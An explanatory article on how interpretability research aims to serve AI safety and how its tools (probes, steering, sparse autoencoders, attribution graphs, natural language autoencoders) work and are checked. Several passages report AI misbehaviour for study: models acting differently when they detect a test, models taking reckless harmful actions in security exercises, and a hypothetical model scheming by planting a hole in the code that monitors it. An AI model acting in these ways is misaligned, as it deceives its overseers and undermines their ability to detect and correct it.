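# What interpretability was hoped to do for AI safety: diagnosing misalignment, building understandable networks, and predicting future systems

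## What did safety researchers hope to gain by looking inside neural networks?

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other modern AI. The companies that make them can read every number inside them without knowing what most of those numbers do. From about 2018, researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, began to argue that this ignorance was itself dangerous and that reducing it could help in several separate ways. They hoped to find out why a model had misbehaved, catch hidden faults before release, build networks that people could understand, predict what later models would do, and learn which fears about AI had some basis.

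Much of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to recover the algorithms a network has learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) compares the field's rise to a change in psychology. Psychologists kept to observable behaviour while they had no tools for studying the mind directly, and later turned to its inner workings with the help of neuroscience.

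### Why nobody writes the algorithm

An ordinary program follows instructions that a person wrote. If a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, it's because a programmer wrote that feature. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses this example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) to show how systems like chatbots are different. He borrows a phrase from Chris Olah, who leads much of Anthropic's interpretability work, to describe them as "grown more than they are built".

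To grow a neural network, engineers typically start by laying out layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero (ReLU). The weights start out random. The engineers then feed the network examples, measure how wrong its outputs are, and use gradient descent to shift every weight slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. After many rounds, the network performs well. People choose the data and the measure of error, but nobody decides what a particular weight is for.

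A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with each input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Anyone who runs the model can record every activation, so the only difficulty is working out what they mean.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed a vocabulary for this after long study of the image classifier InceptionV1. A feature is a property that the activations represent, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. They argued that features correspond to directions, which are particular combinations of neurons in one layer, or sometimes single neurons. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In one circuit, a neuron that detects cars uses input from window detectors for the upper part of its field of view and from wheel detectors for the lower part. In another, two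 separate pathways detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Each pathway suppresses the other, and both then feed into a detector that responds to heads facing either way.

Features and neurons do not always match one to one. One neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The network also forms a clean car detector in one layer, then spreads the car feature in the next layer over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, meaning that a network packs in more features than it has neurons. Superposition makes the network much harder to read, because when a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations at once.

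*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used a very small model to show how a network can pack in more features than it has dimensions. The model compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx, then reconstructs the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W is a table of learned weights and b is a learned offset. Suppose x has five features and h has only two numbers. If the features are nearly always present, the model keeps the two most important and drops the rest. If they are sparse, meaning each is usually absent, it stores extra features as overlapping directions.

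A network can pack features together this way only if they are sparse enough that they rarely occur at the same time. Suppose the five features are arrows of length one, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. When one feature is present at strength 1, the reading along each neighbouring arrow is 0.31, and the reading along each of the two far arrows is −0.81. Adding −0.31 and applying ReLU sets these four false readings to zero and leaves the true one at 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours occur together, both their readings become zero, and the arrow between them registers a feature that is absent. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, exist largely to separate features packed together in this way.

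Recent work has reopened the question of how tangled real networks are. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) describes an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In*. The essay reinterprets an often-cited neuron, which fires for foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, as a detector of pointed things. The neuron also fires for pool tables but does not fire for a snail's shell. Using modern AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that such interpretations can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, particularly when it fires in combination with others.

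### Same behaviour, different reasons

A model is misaligned when it pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. The obvious way to check for this is to test how the model behaves. The case for looking inside begins with a weakness of that method, which is that two models can behave alike in every test for different reasons.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a simple example from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of the screen, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" called for the same moves, and the agent's success was consistent with either goal. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging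 obstacles as competently as before. An agent heading for the wall at the end would have behaved much the same way, so the researchers needed further experiments to find evidence favouring "go right".

A sceptic can fairly answer that this is an argument for better tests. Moving the coin exposed the fault without anyone looking inside the agent, and the fault became far less common when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. Better tests work when the tester can guess which two aims to separate. This is easy in a game with one coin but much harder with a general-purpose chatbot, and harder still if the model can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation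 awareness.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalizes this difficulty. Any test covers a finite set of interactions. Suppose two models respond with identical probabilities across that set, whatever hints of a test they pick up, but differ somewhere outside it. Then every result the test could produce is equally likely from either model, and no rule for judging the results can tell them apart better than chance. The proof is short because this conclusion follows almost directly from the supposition, so the result's importance depends largely on whether such pairs of models can exist. As evidence that they can, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and found that it behaved differently when the prompt only implied one.

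The same mathematics also limits how differently a model can behave in tests and in ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro shows that the gap between the two patterns of behaviour is at most √(2I), where I measures how much the model's inputs reveal about whether it is being tested. If tests looked exactly like ordinary use, I would be zero, and so would the gap. Behavioural tests still find faults, but they cannot certify that none remain.

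*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company revised its explanation of some harmful actions by its models during security exercises. In July 2026 it had called them an honest mistake, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation and the company took that at face value. By September it judged that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and that the same actions were reckless. Much of the case for this change came from studying the transcripts more closely and rerunning them with the evidence altered. Looking inside the models played only a modest part, with readings of their activations weakly suggesting that some of their statements did not match their internal state.

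Behaviour alone may not show which of two models is safe, so other kinds of evidence would help. *Impact stories for model internals* (2023), a write-up of an exercise for AI researchers, gives one reason to examine activations, which is that it is harder for something bad to look good when an observer can see more of the system. It also acknowledges that a powerful enough model might make its internals look good too. Santos-Grueiro considers it an unsolved problem to show that an internal feature reflects lasting alignment rather than behaviour that appears only in tests.

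### Where the hopes were set down

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) is mostly about ways to display what an image classifier detects, but towards the end it suggests using such displays in training. Developers can train a model on people's judgements of its outputs, but this works badly when the fault hardly shows in those outputs. A bias may affect everything the model does, but too faintly for a rater to object to any one answer, or a bad way of deciding may happen to do no harm on the training problems. If raters could see how the model reached its decision, they could train it to decide "for the right reasons". The paper warns in brackets that developers who optimise a model to look right in the display may end up with a model that fools them.

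A year later, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) gave a fuller account. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, wrote it after long exchanges with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, and he stresses that it is his own interpretation. It lists four benefits of interpretability in Olah's order of importance, starting with auditing. Developers can examine what a model has learned before releasing it, and if they find a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they can discard the model and try again. Hubinger adds the condition that the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools. To measure progress, Olah's team used an "auditing game". One researcher tampers with a network, perhaps so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a second researcher has to work out what changed by examining only the network's internals, without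 seeing its errors.

Olah also hoped that better tools would let engineers design networks deliberately, by understanding why a design works and where it will fail. Engineers mostly improved networks by trying things and keeping what scored well. He expected better understanding to change attitudes too. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to fear in a bigger bridge, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they notice when one is missing. Olah granted that the same understanding would probably speed up AI capabilities, but he was willing to bet that safety would gain more.

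Olah ranked feedback on process, the 2018 proposal, below design. He likened it to asking students to show their work. He ranked "microscope AI" last. In this approach, developers train a model to predict, never let it act, and study its internals to find out what it has learned about the world. For example, they could study what the network behind Google Translate has learned about language instead of using it to translate. Olah thought microscope AI was unlikely to compete with systems that act, and put most of his hope in the other three approaches.

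More arguments had appeared by 2022, when Nanda, writing in a personal capacity while at Anthropic, collected 19 of them in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. A small discussion group rated each out of ten. The highest-rated argument was that interpretability would be a "force-multiplier" on other alignment research, because researchers learn more from each experiment when they can see why a model gave a misaligned answer. Auditing for deception came second, auditing in general third (it was the most controversial of the highly rated arguments), and evidence for or against particular fears fourth. Microscope AI, help for regulators and trust between rival developers scored lowest. Nanda asked readers not to take these off-the-cuff scores seriously, and they are useful mainly as a record of what people drawn to the subject expected at the time.

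The group also disagreed about when to use the tools. Nanda preferred to inspect finished models. He reasoned that training gives a model no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so even a deceiver with faultless outputs may not know how to hide from someone who reads its activations. He also feared that using a tool as a training target would make it stop working. Others preferred to use the tools during training. They argued that a model that expected inspection might develop habits that lead to harmful acts without any deceptive thought at the moment of acting. They also thought a tool used during training could steer it away from deceptive models early, because a model would have to be a clumsy deceiver, which the tool could still catch, before it became a skilled one.

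Confidence in the field has gone up and down since. In Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), Scott Alexander recalls that people were optimistic after the advances of 2023 but pessimistic by 2024 and 2025, when methods that had worked on very simple models disappointed on real ones. He writes that some excitement has now returned.

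### What success would look like

**Diagnosis and auditing.** Diagnosis looks for the cause of misbehaviour that someone has already seen. It succeeds if the researcher can identify a cause inside the network and show that changing it changes the behaviour. An audit looks for faults that nobody has yet pointed out. Its standard is higher, because it should find faults that testers without access to the internals would miss, with a tolerable rate of false alarms. *Impact stories for model internals* notes that a rough method is useful if it finds a dangerous capability, but if it finds nothing, developers learn little, because only a very thorough search would justify confidence. Amodei describes full success as a "brain scan" with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, from a tendency to lie to weak points that attackers could exploit. Anthropic aims for interpretability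 to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Nanda thought that a more modest search, for deception alone, might only require inspecting random pieces of a model.

**Understandable design and training for transparency.** Some researchers want networks designed so that people can follow their workings without having to reverse engineer them. Others would keep ordinary networks and use training to reward clear or well-founded reasoning. A new design succeeds if its explanations accurately describe what the network computes and it performs well enough that developers would choose it over an opaque one. Training for transparency has to improve the reasoning itself, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warned early on that it might improve only how the reasoning looks through the interpretability tool. Nanda's group ranked checking a model's internals as part of supervising it fifth,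 and intervening when early signs of misalignment appear during training sixth. It ranked building an interpretability tool directly into the training objective only thirteenth.

Developers would like to know what a model will do before they train it. Nanda hoped for something like scientific laws of how networks work and how they change with scale, and for advance notice of discontinuities, where an ability appears suddenly. His group ranked the general hope seventh and forecasting discontinuities eleventh. Such laws require patterns that hold across networks. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in several image models and suspected that the pattern was general, but they called their evidence anecdotal. To succeed, researchers would have to make predictions about models or stages of training that nobody has yet examined, and those predictions would have to be more accurate than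 extrapolations from past test scores.

**Evidence on threat models.** A threat model is a specific account of how an AI system could cause serious harm, for instance by learning to deceive its developers while it pursues an aim of its own. Amodei observes that some people find the theoretical arguments for such dangers compelling and others find them laughable. He sympathises with both, since nobody has caught a model "red-handed" in real use. Finding the feared mechanism inside a real model could persuade sceptics, bring more people to work on the problem or even support a slowdown. In turn, a failure to find it where the theory predicts it should reduce concern. *Impact stories for model internals* gives the example of whether a model plans towards goals or follows many rules of thumb, which may be hard to establish from inputs and outputs alone. To succeed, researchers need a method that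 could produce evidence either way, and they need to state beforehand which internal findings would count for the threat model and which against it.

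## How do the tools read a network, and how is a reading checked?

All these hopes depend on tools that turn activations into something a person can understand. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of activations for each token at every layer. In Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, each list has 2,304 numbers. Most tools start from one of these lists, which this section calls h. Researchers can record h, or overwrite it and run the rest of the model on the altered numbers.

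Suppose a researcher claims that a certain pattern in h represents harmful intent in a user's request. The pattern should at least correlate with harmful intent, appearing for harmful requests and not for harmless ones. But a model may carry information that it never uses, so showing that it uses the pattern requires a causal test, in which the researcher changes the pattern and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Even if it does, other mechanisms may contribute to the same behaviour, and the reading is complete only if it accounts for all of that behaviour. How much evidence is enough depends on the purpose. A simple alarm for harmful requests needs only a correlation that holds up on new requests, while a guarantee that a model has no hidden faults would need a nearly complete reading.

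### Probes

A linear probe gives each activation h a score, w·h + b. It multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in w, adds up the results and then adds a fixed offset b. To train a probe, researchers record activations for examples with and without a property, and adjust w and b until the scores separate the two groups.

As a small example, suppose h has only two numbers and training has produced w = (1, −1) and b = −1. A harmful request gives h = (3, 1), so its score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. A harmless request gives h = (1, 2), so its score is 1 − 2 − 1 = −2. A request with a score above zero counts as harmful. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns these scores into probabilities of harm, about 73% and 12%.

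In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether probes could detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a larger model in the same family. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set. On these unfamiliar prompts, a linear probe had about a 99.9% chance of scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The team was surprised that such a simple method worked so well.

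That makes probes promising as alarms, but the evidence is only a correlation and does not show that this direction affects Gemma's responses. A probe can also pick up the wrong property. In an early version of the team's data, some harmless examples were questions, but every harmful example was an instruction. A probe could have done well on that data by detecting question marks. The team found this and other accidental differences and removed them before the final comparison.

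### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. A common way to find v is to run the model on two contrasting groups of prompts and subtract one group's average activation from the other's. In the small example, if harmful requests average (3, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 2), then v = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). Adding v to the harmless activation (1, 2) with α = 1 gives (3, 1), and the probe's score rises from −2 to 1. With α = 0.5, the result is (2, 1.5), which scores −0.5.

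These changes in the score follow from the arithmetic, so they aren't evidence about the model. The evidence comes from how the model behaves after its later layers process the altered activation. If the model now refuses a harmless request, the direction has some causal influence on refusal.

A large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so a fair test uses a carefully chosen size and also tries random vectors of that size. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector for Claude Opus 4.6 from two matched prompts, only one of which told the model it was being tested. They added the vector at every layer, at about a tenth of the typical size of an activation, because pushes of that size generally left the model's text coherent. Even a successful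 push does not prove that the model uses that direction when it runs normally.

Ablation comes closer to answering that question because it removes something already there. A researcher can set a feature to zero, or remove a direction from the activation h by computing h − (h·u)u, where u is the direction scaled to length one. If the behaviour persists, the model did not need that component or had a substitute for it. Patching involves running the model on two prompts and copying part of the activation from one run into the other. This keeps the altered values closer to ones the model produces.

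*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied close relatives of both methods to a simple piece of reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers identified and labelled groups of features for Dallas, Texas and capitals before running the tests. They then set each group to a negative multiple of its usual value, a stronger change than setting it to zero.

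Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that prepare the model to name a capital made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most convincing test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

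The two-step explanation passes a causal test but is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues found that a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside the two steps.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, someone has to name the property and collect examples of it first. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE takes an activation and computes a list of feature strengths, z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), most of which should be zero. It then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec, where each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The dictionary is large, often with 32 times as many features as h has numbers. Training adjusts all the weights to make this quantity as small as possible, on average, over many activations:

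‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The penalty λ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, so a larger λ pushes the SAE towards fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

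The formula has no term for meaning, but researchers hoped that a sparse description of an activation would use the same features as the network itself. If so, Smith and colleagues reasoned, a probe built on a few SAE features should generalise better than an ordinary probe, because it would be less able to pick up accidental patterns.

They found the opposite. The best single SAE feature could not separate even the training prompts well. Probes that combined about 20 features could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind. But they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks and disguises. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The SAEs also seem to discard relevant information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activation ĥ scored about 0.002 lower than one trained on h on familiar kinds of prompt, and 0.048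 lower on unfamiliar ones.

It's hard to say exactly what went wrong. Perhaps the model too represents harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features to capture it. Or the SAEs may have missed the right concepts or learned distorted versions of them. Smith and colleagues came to doubt whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at this task. They also note that they used SAEs to clean the data, which probably helped the linear probe.

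The team cut back its SAE work partly because of this experiment and partly because other groups had reported poor results for SAEs in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find realistic tasks where they beat simpler methods. They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs. For the time being, they turned to other work, such as comparing models and studying models trained to deceive, but kept SAEs as one tool among several.

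Another group, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple baselines could match SAEs even at jobs where SAEs had at first looked useful, such as spotting poor-quality data. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the same project, says that SAEs repeatedly gave promising results, but their advantage disappeared once the researchers, who had wanted SAEs to do better, tried hard to find a strong alternative.

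Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs find the right features. Nobody knows the right features of a real model, so they made artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They also gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features, which are unknown for a real model. When some features were much more common than others, as happens in practice, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% in an easier test where every feature was equally common.

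An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well even when most of the features it has learned are wrong. The SAEs missed rare features in particular, which is also a problem for safety work because a feature connected with deception, for example, may seldom be active.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models and compared them with versions in which they had fixed some components at random values or kept them close to random ones. The scores were similar:

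| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well people or models can interpret the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of these baselines are only partly random. In one version, each feature's direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, so a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it (1 would be a perfect match). The comparison shows that a good score on these measures is weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a model uses, which is how Korznikov and colleagues interpret it. It doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing, because a baseline with this much freedom can learn a lot too.

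The best remaining argument for SAEs is that they can help people discover things they had not thought to look for. Smith and colleagues noticed the question marks in Google DeepMind's data because one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to them. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone unless they had read through the data. Kantamneni and colleagues had some success at this kind of discovery with an ordinary probe, by looking at the texts that activated it most strongly. But someone has to choose a property before training a probe. If a model behaves strangely and nobody has a theory, an SAE at least provides a list of features that might explain the behavior.

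### Attribution graphs

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the network. Researchers use attribution graphs to try to trace how features at different layers and tokens lead to a particular output. Lindsey and colleagues found the Dallas, Texas and capital features with this method.

*Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper that introduced the method, starts by building a more readable stand-in for the model. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to imitate the model's neurons using features that are mostly inactive. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The stand-in uses the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, but does not explain them. It also includes "error nodes", which correct whatever the transcoder got wrong on the prompt being studied. The researchers then calculate how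 strongly each active feature contributes to other features and to the output, remove those that contribute little, and group features with related meanings by hand.

These graphs can show researchers things they did not expect. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise and choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing those features and adding one for "green" at the line break changed the probabilities for the last word, but doing the same at other tokens had no effect.

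Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in the successes, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they cannot tell whether the model did not plan or the transcoder lacked the right features.

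The stand-in may also reach the right output through different steps from the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model. These tests are not fully independent of the graph, because the method holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, and some effects before that layer are bound to match the graph. They put most weight on changes in the model's final output, where the graph's prediction can fail.

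### Natural language autoencoders

Trained researchers need some effort to interpret features and graphs, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary words. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of the language model, the activation verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. Another copy, the activation reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild it accurately.

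Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the round trip by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ the average one. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the NLA does no better than guessing the average. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the NLA gives an error of 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. Their NLAs reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

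A language model cannot at first interpret an activation inserted where it expects a word, so an untrained verbaliser produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and guess what a model's activations would represent at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses, which gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to train the verbaliser further. It writes several descriptions of an activation and learns to favour those that lead to a better reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns from its errors.

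NLAs also allow causal tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the couplet about the carrot and took the NLA's description at the line break, which mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to refer to a mouse and a house, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. The model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

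A subtler test used a prompt that asked for an odd number but hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. The result is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit did not mention the answer it produced. However, the setting is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

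### What NLAs get wrong

NLA descriptions contain invented details. In the couplet example, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations and found that they are usually close to the text's subject. For example, the NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. For the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's general theme were right, but only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details were, according to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training.

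Anyone with the original text can catch this kind of mistake. Claims about what the model was thinking are much harder to check, and the accuracy figures for claims about the text may not apply to them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens, which were more often true in their tests. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

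A verbaliser could also add its own conclusions. It is a full language model, so if an activation contains two numbers that the target model is about to multiply, the verbaliser could calculate the product itself and report an answer that the target had not reached. Probes and SAEs do much simpler calculations, so they are less able to do this, but they may miss information that the target does not store as a direction. An NLA could in principle find that information.

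The verbaliser and reconstructor might also develop a private code that carries the real information in word choice or order. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so they found little sign of a code. They suspect that enough further training would produce one.

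The outside experiments in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* raise a more basic doubt about the round-trip score. The researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and varied the guesses that Claude supplied at the start. In one run, they added to every guess a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence within the first 100 of about 780 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstruction. This is reassuring, since it suggests training can remove at least some of the errors that Claude's guesses introduce into an NLA.

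In another run, the researchers asked Claude to make every statement about the text false. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the normally trained NLA's 0.70, but only 0.7% of its claims fitted the text. For the normal NLA, reinforcement learning lowered that share from 21% to 7.6%.

False descriptions can support a good reconstruction, probably partly because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even in its false guesses. When the researchers trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of each guess, which deals with that last word, it still reached 0.67. A few accurate words therefore seem to account for most of the reconstruction's quality. The false claims may also vary with the text in ways that the reconstructor can learn to decode.

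Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and the researchers trained on a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used, so the results may not hold for larger models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was far more accurate about its texts but had a lower FVE, 0.61, so the comparison is no reason to treat the round-trip score as a measure of truth.

### How NLAs compare with other tools

NLAs seem useful for producing hypotheses, including in tests where automated investigators looked for a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared them with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. An oracle lets a researcher ask directly about a property, but the question may prompt a plausible guess, while an NLA receives no such hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some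 oracles themselves and found that simply rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction, and that the oracles sometimes confidently made up answers. Starting an oracle from an NLA improved it, but first training the model to reproduce the text before the activation needed less compute and often worked about as well.

The computation each tool needs also limits what it can do. A probe needs little more than one multiplication for each number in h, so developers could run it on everything a model reads and writes. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. They had to choose which parts of long transcripts to examine, so they could miss something by not running the NLA in the right place.

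Researchers can sometimes use one tool to check another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported NLA descriptions, although the descriptions were often more specific than the features. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that an NLA can sometimes produce a sensible label for an SAE feature when given only its direction, though they do not know why this works. Lin helps run Neuronpedia, a public site where anyone can try these tools. He and Chanin have asked other researchers to develop reliable, hard-to-game tests for NLAs.

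## Can looking inside show why a model misbehaved?

Diagnosis is easier than searching for hidden faults because researchers know which behaviour they need to explain. They can often reproduce it and check whether removing a suspected cause makes it stop. Nanda's force-multiplier argument applies most directly to diagnosis. If researchers know why a model still misbehaves after a safety technique, they can improve the technique instead of guessing what to try next.

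In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, compares finding out why a model misbehaved to fixing software. A programmer can add print statements, which display a few chosen values as the program runs, but each run yields little information and the programmer may build up a misleading picture. A debugger, which lets the programmer pause the program and inspect its state, often reveals several false assumptions at once. Gao also warns against fixes that nobody understands. People who change settings until a broken program works again cannot tell when it will next fail, and Gao thinks the same is true of safety measures that work for unknown reasons.

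Comparing interpretability tools to a debugger makes the current tools sound more reliable than they are. A debugger correctly displays variables that a programmer named, whereas NLAs produce false details and SAEs miss features. Gao uses the comparison to argue for understanding networks fully, but finding one fault may require only partial understanding. One reader of the essay replied that a plan for better debugging would look quite different from a plan for full understanding.

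Google DeepMind's interpretability team makes this narrower case in *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* (2025). Suppose a model inserts a security hole into the code that monitors it. The model may have been confused, or it may have been scheming, meaning deliberately and covertly pursuing aims its developers would oppose. Confusion would call for a much milder response. Scheming would justify raising the alarm and perhaps drastic action, but the developers would need strong evidence to persuade others. The team thinks interpretability is suited to telling the two apart because researchers need only enough evidence about one incident, not proof that the model is safe in general.

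### From symptom to cause

For a complete diagnosis, researchers record the behaviour, list rival explanations, and look for signs inside the model that would distinguish them. They then change the suspected cause to see whether the behaviour changes. Finally, they fix the cause and test the model again. Few published cases include every step.

One case that comes fairly close began when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. In one transcript, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka, but the word doesn't seem to have been the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on the transcript and found that its descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

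The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers checked five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In every one, the NLA mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages, a pattern that random confabulation would not produce.

A model might learn such a habit from faulty training examples in which someone translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. To predict the response, the model would have to guess the user's "real" language from faint cues. The researchers searched the training data for such examples and found them.

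The match is good evidence, though the strongest test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the switching stops. The idea of looking for them came from the NLA, but a simple search for training examples whose prompt and response were in different languages might also have found them, if somebody had thought to run it.

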